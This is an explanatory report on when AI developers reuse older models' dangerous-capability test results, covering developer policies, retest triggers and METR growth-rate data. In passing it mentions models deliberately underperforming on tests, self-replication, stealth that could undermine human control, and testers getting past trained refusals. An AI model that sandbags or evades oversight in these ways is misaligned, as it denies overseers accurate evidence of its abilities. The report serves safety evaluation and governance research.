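# Skipping AI risk domains on the strength of older models' results

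## What it means to skip a risk domain because earlier models were weak in it

Developers of advanced AI models test many of them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as planning a cyberattack or helping someone make a pathogen. Few developers can test every model in depth for every such ability. They often examine one field closely and test another lightly or not at all, because earlier models did poorly in it and the new model seems unlikely to be much better. That choice depends on whether the earlier results still apply, since each score came from a different model and reflects the tools and effort used in that test.

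### Domains, thresholds and tests

A *risk domain* is a field in which an AI model might enable severe harm. Companies' lists of these domains differ but overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some lists include automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems, as a separate domain.

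Within a domain, developers set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which they have said they need stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's describes a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Test scores don't directly show whether a model meets a description like that, so developers choose an *alert threshold*, a test score set below the capability threshold, and look more closely once a model reaches it. The margin between the two is the *safety buffer*, which has to cover any progress made before the next test.

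A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would contribute to severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes three common kinds, which need very different amounts of time and resources. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one, mostly on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score), and takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill whose absence currently holds attackers back, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the findings are worrying. In a threat simulation, testers act out a substantial part of an attack from end to end, for instance by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model. The report describes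 these simulations as extremely resource intensive and notes that developers may be unable to run one for every model.

The results of all these tests depend on the tester's effort as well as the model. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the best a model can do. It includes writing good prompts, getting past the model's trained refusals, and building a *scaffold* (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It also includes allowing plenty of *test-time compute*, the computing a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. The same model may score lower if the tester does less of any of this.

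### Why deep tests are scarce

Researchers need human participants to measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices through a program of 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to test the models available that summer, and published about six months after the last session. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of this kind; the median trial they discussed had 110 participants. When a new model appears, researchers have to recruit a new group, and comparisons with the old group are unreliable because people have meanwhile become more used to working with AI.

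Expert *red-teaming*, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help out of a model, is quicker to set up. But it requires virologists or professional hackers, and a team working on one domain can't work on another at the same time. For nuclear weapons, a bigger budget would not be enough. OpenAI points out that the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

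Automated question sets are cheaper because, once someone has written one, a developer pays for little more than computing time to run it on each new model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing suite of automated tests, meant to keep pace with models that improve more often and sometimes without a major new training run. The company also kept expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

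### The skip decision and its three degrees

A *skip decision* is a choice to test a given model only lightly, or not at all, in a domain. Developers do this to three degrees.

Sometimes a developer skips a domain by leaving it off the list of risks it tracks. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main safety policy and put nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", for which it is still developing tests. Weak results from earlier models are only one possible reason for leaving a domain out. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, and old results mainly help judge whether it is plausible. An unlisted domain has no test date, so the routine release process doesn't prompt anyone to check whether the reason for leaving it out still holds.

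In other cases the domain is on the list, but the developer doesn't test the new model in it. Instead, the developer relies on a *carried-over result*, an earlier model's test result used as evidence about a newer model. The *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release, may then repeat an old figure or refer to an earlier card. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip capability assessments altogether for models they expect to stay well below the best existing models on broad indicators such as general reasoning.

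The mildest form of skipping is to run a quick test, usually an automated one, and save the in-depth test for a model that reaches the alert threshold. An outsider may not recognize this as skipping, since the model still gets a new score. But the developer relied partly on older models' results in deciding that a quick test would be enough.

### Priors, and when they go stale

In statistics, a *prior* is what a person believes before looking at new evidence. A tester who has watched three models fail at writing attack software expects the fourth to fail too. Testers need such expectations to plan tests, and the expectations are usually useful. A *stale prior* is a belief about a new model that is based on older models' results and is no longer accurate.

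Age alone does not make a prior stale. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates the age of a tested model from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion is still properly supported after models, tools and surrounding systems have changed. An old result remains evidence about the model that was tested, but the range of other models it can be extended to shrinks. Iacono adds that a full rerun after every release would be costly and often unnecessary, and proposes allocating effort according to how sensitive a claim is to change and how much depends on it.

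An outdated prior misleads a developer even if the developer runs a quick test. Suppose the test flags 80% of models over a threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those under it. A developer who starts with a 2% chance that the new model is over the threshold should lower that estimate to about 0.5% after a clean result. If the right starting figure was 30%, the same result leaves a chance of almost 9%. The 0.5% estimate is reassuring mostly because the developer started with such a low prior.

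A developer can misjudge in good faith how long a finding will hold. Academics with no product to release extend old results in much the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models. The median paper used models clearly weaker than the best available at the time of testing, yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. They criticize reporting norms and incentives, and expressly do not allege bad faith.

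### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has five risk domains on its list: biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. It plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its one team that can run deep tests needs three weeks for each domain, so it can test only two. The team picks biological weapons and cyberattack, where last year's model scored highest. For the other three domains, the developer reuses last year's scores, which were 10 for nuclear weapons, 20 for automated AI research and 35 for chemical weapons, on a scale of 0 to 100 with the alert threshold at 60.

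There is a good case for this plan. Deep tests in all five domains would take fifteen weeks. Where the last model scored 10, three weeks of specialist work would very probably confirm what everybody expected and change no decision, while spending those weeks on biological weapons might well change one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if a model appears far from a threshold, a modest improvement over its predecessor may not call for a deep test, because even a large error in the score would not put the model near the threshold. It also warns that this reasoning weakens as models get closer to the threshold, and that developers may prefer to test too much, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running an extra test.

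For the plan to be safe, the following has to hold in each skipped domain:

old score + what the old test missed + what has been gained since < 60

Suppose last year's tests fell 10 points short of the older model's true best, and a year of progress and new tools adds another 20. The score is then 40 for nuclear weapons and 50 for automated AI research, both under the line, but 65 for chemical weapons, which is over it. The developer's records still show 35 for chemical weapons. Without a new test, the developer can only estimate the two added numbers, though the deep tests it did run are some help. If the new model gained 5 points on biological weapons, a gain of 20 on chemical weapons seems less likely, but a gain of 30 on biological weapons would leave the old chemical score of very little use.

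However, results in one domain are only a rough guide to another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, describes each harm as having a barrier that attackers need expertise, money and materials to get over, and a model as adding to what they have. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, and training favors skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so models have quickly become more useful to attackers there. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium and specialized factories, which no model supplies. A low nuclear score may therefore still be informative after a low cyberattack score from the same date no longer is.

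### Four ways an old result can mislead

An old result can mislead for several reasons. Models may have become more capable since the test, or new training or tools may have brought out abilities that the test missed. The test may also have been too weak, or the threshold or the threat may have changed.

Models' abilities ordinarily grow, and developers work hard to make that happen. A common measure of this growth is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. This growth can weaken a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) observes that the developer will be actively trying to build many of the abilities that could undermine its own argument. It recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case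 stays valid, and why. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that evidence may hold for years in older fields but may become obsolete within months or even weeks in AI.

Developers can also uncover abilities without building a larger model. One way is to give an existing model *reasoning training*, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to work through a problem at length before answering. Better scaffolds and more test-time compute require no retraining, so they can overturn a result for the same model that produced it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. For this reason, OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

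A weak test misleads even about the model it was run on, and skipping a domain because of its result extends the error to newer models. Some tests are weak because they include too few attempts. If a model fails all 10 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 300 straight failures the upper limit is about 1%, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts at 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result can prove and compared eight sets of safety tests with that limit. The tests were adequate for frequent harms but fell several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

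Trials with people are also often small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recounts that the research organization RAND used 15 teams in an early trial of biological attack planning. With so few teams, only a large effect would have stood out. Another limit, pointed out by a specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, is that a trial has to follow a particular route to the harm, and finding no effect on that route does not rule out the others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a red team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had limited access or resources.

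Lastly, the level of capability that counts as dangerous may change even if a new model is no better than its predecessor. A developer may rewrite a threshold, so that the old score no longer shows whether a model meets it. Attackers may gain what they lacked from better laboratory services or from a second AI model that is strong where the first is weak. Users may also become more skilled. The standard of comparison can drift too. If testers always measure a model's help against the tools people already have, and those tools include last year's AI, each new model appears to add little while the total help from AI keeps rising. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI avoids it in its biological and chemical threshold by always using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

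## The rules that let an earlier result stand, and what ends its validity

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on when a model needs new tests for dangerous capabilities. All three have since rewritten their rules, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now rely on their own judgment in place of most of the fixed numbers. The basic procedure, which exempts some models from a full assessment at each step, has changed less. The company decides whether the rules cover a model, compares it with the last model it assessed in full, and judges whether the difference matters. It then runs a full assessment or lets the earlier one stand.

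### Which models the rules cover

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A frontier model is one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. The company counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The earlier assessment therefore covers an updated version at first, even after a lot of further training. Reasoning training is usually a form of further training. Google DeepMind may also check models behind the frontier, but doesn't promise to. Small releases, for example to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without an assessment if the company's governance body accepts the risk.

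OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless the company already has a report showing that its safeguards address the resulting risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and existing models released under significantly different conditions, such as with their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) made public. Every covered model goes through the full set of automated tests, so OpenAI can't release a major model on older results alone. Older results matter before these tests, when OpenAI judges whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold, and afterward, when it decides whether to add expert-led tests.

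The rules are less clear for smaller updates. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their abilities have risen "unexpectedly". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model distilled or fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of material) from one below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected when the framework came out that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The objection is fair, although OpenAI did not fully exempt these models, since the rules still apply after a large gain. But someone has to notice the gain first, and without a required test, that depends on general benchmarks, staff who happen to look, or users.

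### The comparison with an earlier model

Once a model falls under the rules, the developer compares it with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and it is the quickest of the three kinds of test described earlier. Google DeepMind bases its comparison on a model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists coding, reasoning and handling many languages among the abilities the company checks.

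General benchmarks are quick to run on every version, and they usually pick up a large improvement, but they are worse at finding narrow gains. A model might become much better at troubleshooting laboratory work, for example after training on more biology, while its coding and language scores barely moved. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to reduce this problem by comparing models on material closer to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It also planned to combine the results into a weighted average, which can itself hide a narrow gain. If five sets of questions count equally and a model gains 20 points on one and nothing on the others, the average rises by only 4.

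The choice of older model matters too, because small improvements add up. Suppose a developer releases six updates in a row, each as large an improvement as training the previous version with 1.3 times as much computation. Each step is small, but the sixth update is equivalent to a 4.8-fold increase over the starting point. A developer that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor could go on indefinitely without a full assessment. Anthropic's version 2 policies avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through comprehensive testing. Google DeepMind did not specify the older model in version 3.0 of its procedure, but in version 3.1 it specified the last model version to have had a full assessment.

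Even a well-run comparison can only show that the new model is about as capable as the old one, so any error in the old test carries over. Repeating the comparison for several generations does not correct the error, and the developer may become more confident because each comparison found little difference.

### Fixed triggers

After the comparison, the developer needs a rule for how much the models can differ before the earlier result no longer stands. Google DeepMind and Anthropic at first set numerical limits based on *effective compute*, which expresses a model's improvement as the extra training computing that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computing, its effective compute has risen fourfold, whether the improvement came from more computing or better methods.

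Version 1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed to test the company's models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By its rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. As a safety buffer, the company planned to design tests that a model would pass before it came within either interval of the capability threshold. A model that failed such a test would still be more than one interval from the threshold, so the next test would come in time. The reasoning is sound if the designers can calibrate the tests that precisely.

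Anthropic had a similar scheme. In its first policy, from September 2023, it tested every three months and required a buffer equal to a sixfold rise. In October 2024 it revised the rule, and version 2.2 kept the revised form. Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment, which meant that at least one of two things had happened:

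- effective compute, measured with automated tests in risk-relevant domains, had risen fourfold or more;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of bringing out abilities had accumulated.

The company set a six-month limit because it could not measure how much those methods added. A model that met neither condition needed "no further testing", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it. A model at 3.9 times the effective compute of its predecessor after five months could therefore go without further testing. But if a model was still being improved, a comprehensive result could cover it for no more than six months, however small the measured gains.

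Anthropic held models that met a trigger to a stricter, full assessment. Testers had to try the model without its safety training, allow for the tools and methods a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how far scores might rise before the next round. The company then had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. Anthropic did not bear the same burden of proof when it decided to skip the full assessment.

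Anthropic did not fully meet these requirements in its first year, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, some tests lacked basic elicitation such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk. The three-day delay matters little, but the missing buffer is more serious, because it was the reason a clean result was supposed to last until the next test. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

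### Judging whether a change matters

Google DeepMind had planned to put its first framework into effect by early 2025. In version 2, published that February, it instead said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). It gave no figure for how often it would test or how large an increase would count as exceptional.

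In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind promised to assess a model's risks again whenever a later version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because a material change might undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The duty lasted until the company retired the model or released a more capable one. The company said it need not repeat the steps of an assessment where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate".

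In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind turned that explanation into a separate condition. A later version now needs a full assessment only if its abilities have materially increased and the company believes the increase could materially undermine its earlier justification. To check for this, staff carry out a *material capability change assessment* after a round of further training. They can choose to add light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

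The change makes some sense, because a model that has become much better at translation does not need a new nuclear weapons assessment. A general improvement in reasoning or coding is harder to judge without a full assessment, which would measure its effect on a dangerous skill. Google DeepMind's example of a change that would undermine the justification is a model reaching a threshold that the previous version had not. Staff have to judge whether that could have happened before they decide whether to run the assessment designed to find out. If they believe the old model was far below the threshold, they will probably conclude that the new one is too.

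Anthropic dropped its numerical triggers in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each model, the company gives its test results and other evidence, the safeguards in place, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It expects to analyze similar models together, and must justify the grouping.

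A new release does not by itself require a Risk Report. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model significantly raises the risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic may take up to six months to cover any other released model in a report, and may then analyze it together with an older model. It still publishes a system card for that model in the meantime.

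The three-to-six-month schedule requires Anthropic to publish a report but not to repeat any particular test, so it does not restore a fixed testing interval. A carried-over result can therefore appear in several reports. This improves on the old policy because readers can see the company relying on that result, unless the company redacts that part.

### Alert thresholds when the interval is not fixed

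Google DeepMind still uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. How early the warning needs to come depends on the rate of progress and the time between assessments. If a score of 80 would show real danger and models gain 5 points a month, an alert threshold of 60 gives four months' warning. That is enough if the developer assesses models every three months, but not if it assesses them every six. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the warning shrinks to two months, so the developer has to test more often or lower the alert threshold to 50.

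Google DeepMind writes that it may run its tests more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. The wording doesn't oblige it to do either. The company would also need recent results in a domain to see that progress there had sped up, and it has none for a domain it has been skipping. Version 1 of the framework included a planned interval between tests, which outsiders could compare with the buffer. The framework has had no planned interval since version 2, so nobody outside the company can tell how much progress the buffer has to cover.

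A company can also raise an alert threshold. If a model reaches the threshold but the company finds that it is still far from the capability threshold and that its risks are acceptable, the response may include resetting the alert. This is reasonable if the old test has become too easy, since an alert that every model triggers is not useful. But it also lets the company respond to a warning by raising the threshold, and the main safeguard against raising it wrongly is the quality of the closer assessment that follows the alert.

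In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind added *Tracked Capability Levels*, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company could not rule out their undermining human control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company announcement updated in April 2026, says the levels are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches one already needs safeguards in proportion to its risk, whereas an alert threshold is only a warning. The main effect on retesting is that a finding of "below the threshold" can stop being true at a lower level of ability. Cyberattack and harmful manipulation have no such level yet.

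For automated AI research, Google DeepMind also allows itself to judge the risk partly by how much AI has sped up its own work. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. With weapons or cyberattack, by contrast, outsiders may work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a model's abilities. The evidence from its own research is less likely to become outdated, because the company produces it every day.

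### Domains that never reach the test

All of these steps apply only if the domain is on the company's list. At OpenAI, a risk must meet all five criteria described earlier to become a Tracked Category, which the company measures for every covered release. A harm counts as severe only if it could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counts as new only if nobody could have caused it on that scale or for that cost with the tools available in 2021. A risk is measurable only if OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for harm.

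Three categories met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Risks that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become Research Categories. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in this group along with four other risks, including models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that can copy and sustain themselves without human help. It promises to study these threats and share summaries where feasible, but not to test each new model for them. A domain can therefore go untested because nobody yet knows how to measure it well, rather than because there is evidence that models are weak in it.

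OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same revision, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It did not cite distance from a threshold. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Neither company based its decision on a new test result. OpenAI has since included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. But it calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

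A domain can also be on the list and still get little direct testing. OpenAI groups biological and chemical weapons together, prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. A model could in principle improve at chemistry without scoring higher on the biological tests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, point out that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. The new policy didn't explain the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic, but a reader cannot tell whether that view came from test results, the physical obstacles to building a weapon,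 or something else.

### The European Union's conditions

The EU has written a version of the same rule into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must keep a report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI says it updates a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. Every six months it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

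The Code defines that last category by comparing the new model with a reference model whose risks the developer has no reason to think unacceptable. The comparison covers one large-scale risk at a time and has three conditions. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in the new model's design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

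These conditions are stricter than the companies' own. A developer has to check each relevant benchmark separately, so that an average can't hide a large gain on one of them. It must also consider changes in tools and safeguards as well as in the model. The allowance for small gains still leaves room for judgment, and light benchmarks can miss the same things here as elsewhere. The reference model's result may also be wrong.

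When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. If a developer has already recorded that a finding depends on, for example, attackers lacking a certain tool, it will more easily notice when that changes and will have a harder time explaining why it did nothing.

### Numbers or judgment

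Anthropic has given the fullest case for moving away from fixed numbers. In its 2026 changelog, it says the three-month schedule pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones or better methods. It also found that detailed testing rules can become outdated as research advances, and that the science was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Effective compute is an imperfect guide, because some gains come without a new training run. With a fixed threshold, a developer that tests at a fourfold rise in effective compute may treat a threefold rise as safe, although nobody has shown that dangerous abilities arrive on that schedule.

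The main argument for numeric triggers is that the company judges its own model. A company deciding whether its model has changed "materially" usually has a release date in mind, and finding that it has changed means more work and perhaps a delay. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself had a related worry about its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A company has a similar, if weaker, reason to find that an update is not material. A fixed trigger makes that harder, at least inside the company, where employees and directors can see the figures. Outsiders seldom know a model's effective compute, but they can check whether six months have passed.

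Outside review could provide some of what the numbers did, but so far there is little of it. A GovAI team member's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the clearer procedure but criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment without saying when it would bring in outside experts or what they would see. Anthropic has gone further, but it promises an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. A decision that a new model is not significantly more capable than an old one would not by itself trigger an outside review.

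Anthropic's version 2 policies used both numbers and judgment. The fourfold rise and the six months set a minimum for testing, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could add a test below it but had no stated power to cancel one above it. An expert could therefore still react to something no formula anticipated, which is the main benefit of judgment. Google DeepMind's current rule also lets the company skip a full assessment of a later version with materially greater abilities if the company believes its earlier justification still holds.

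## How quickly a finding of "far from the threshold" expires

Staff who decide that an old result still holds are guessing how far below the threshold the last tested model was, how fast models have improved since, and how uneven the improvement has been, even if they don't write their guesses down. Putting those guesses into a formula gives the old result an expiry date. The formula here is a simple illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy.

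### The formula

Suppose testers can measure ability on a scale where each doubling represents the same amount of progress. The chance that a new model has crossed the threshold is then

Φ((g·t − d) / (s·√(t/6)))

- *d* is the distance from the old model to the threshold, in doublings. A model at one-eighth of the threshold is three doublings away.
- *g* is the number of doublings per month. If ability doubles every seven months, *g* is 1/7.
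- *t* is the number of months since the old test.
- *s* is the spread of jumps over six months, meaning how far progress typically strays from the trend in that time. If *s* is 0.8, progress ends up within 0.8 doublings of the trend in about two-thirds of six-month periods.
- Φ is the normal distribution function, the familiar bell curve added up from the left. It turns the number in the brackets into a probability: 50% for 0, about 16% for −1 and about 2% for −2.

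The numerator is the expected progress minus the distance to the threshold, so it stays negative until the trend reaches the threshold. The denominator is the uncertainty, which grows with the square root of time because fast and slow periods partly cancel out. The spread over two years is therefore twice the spread over six months, although the period is four times as long.

As an illustration, take a model with a time horizon of 5 hours and a threshold at 40 hours. The distance is three doublings (5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 40). With *s* at 0.8, the chance that a new model has crossed the threshold is:

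| Months since the test | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 9 | 4% | 30% |
| 12 | 13% | 62% |

If a developer accepts a 5% chance of error, the old result lasts a little over nine months at the slow rate and six at the fast one. A straight extrapolation of the trend wouldn't put models at the 40-hour threshold until month 21 at the slow rate, or just before month 11 at the fast one, so the result expires roughly halfway to the threshold date in each case.

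The risk also rises steeply after the expiry date. At the fast rate, a three-month delay raises it from 5% to 30%. A developer with an outdated estimate of the growth rate could retest too late without noticing. If it assumed a doubling time of seven months when the true figure was 3.6 months, it would retest after nine and a half months, believing that the risk had just reached 5%. By then the risk would be about 35%.

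### What METR's data say about the growth rate

Both rates in the example come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It has published time horizons since March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method and reanalyze the data. METR recruits software engineers to attempt tasks such as writing a function or training a small AI system, and times them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Each AI model then tries the same tasks several times, and a program scores the answers. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

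log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. In the equation, *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, regardless of how long the AI takes.

METR originally found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used 228 tasks, found the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar acceleration in several measures of ability, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work that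 is hard to check automatically.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Progress may be faster still inside a leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025.

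The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So 3.6 months is a reasonable rate for a domain that is mostly coding, such as much of cyberattack, but it could be much too fast for one that depends on judgment or physical work.

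### How well the starting point is known

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is better established than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings. Counting the engineers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

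The longest horizons are the hardest to measure, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models and few people have been paid to do them. The January task set had 31 tasks that were supposed to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Changes in the tasks also shifted the scores of models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

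The 5-hour model in the example resembles Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated in January at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the true horizon was at the top of that interval, it was only 1.7 doublings short of 40 hours, and the six-month risk at the fast rate was about 47% instead of 5%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes the 40-hour threshold, so a developer relying on it couldn't confidently say that the model was below the threshold on the day of the test.

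A doubling may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters most to a developer deciding whether to skip a domain if the old model was weak. A model with a 4-minute horizon looks nearly three doublings away from a 30-minute threshold, but a small improvement could take its successor most of the way.

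### Why a low score looks safer than it is

Most tests of dangerous capabilities report the percentage of tasks a model completed, which understates early progress. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time and its odds of success double at a steady pace. Successive doublings bring the score to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first doubling adds two points and the fifth adds fifteen, although the odds double each time. Getting from 2% to 50% takes 5.6 doublings. If the alert threshold is 50%, a tester may reasonably call a model that scores 12% far below it, even though the model has already made about half the doublings needed to get there from 2%.

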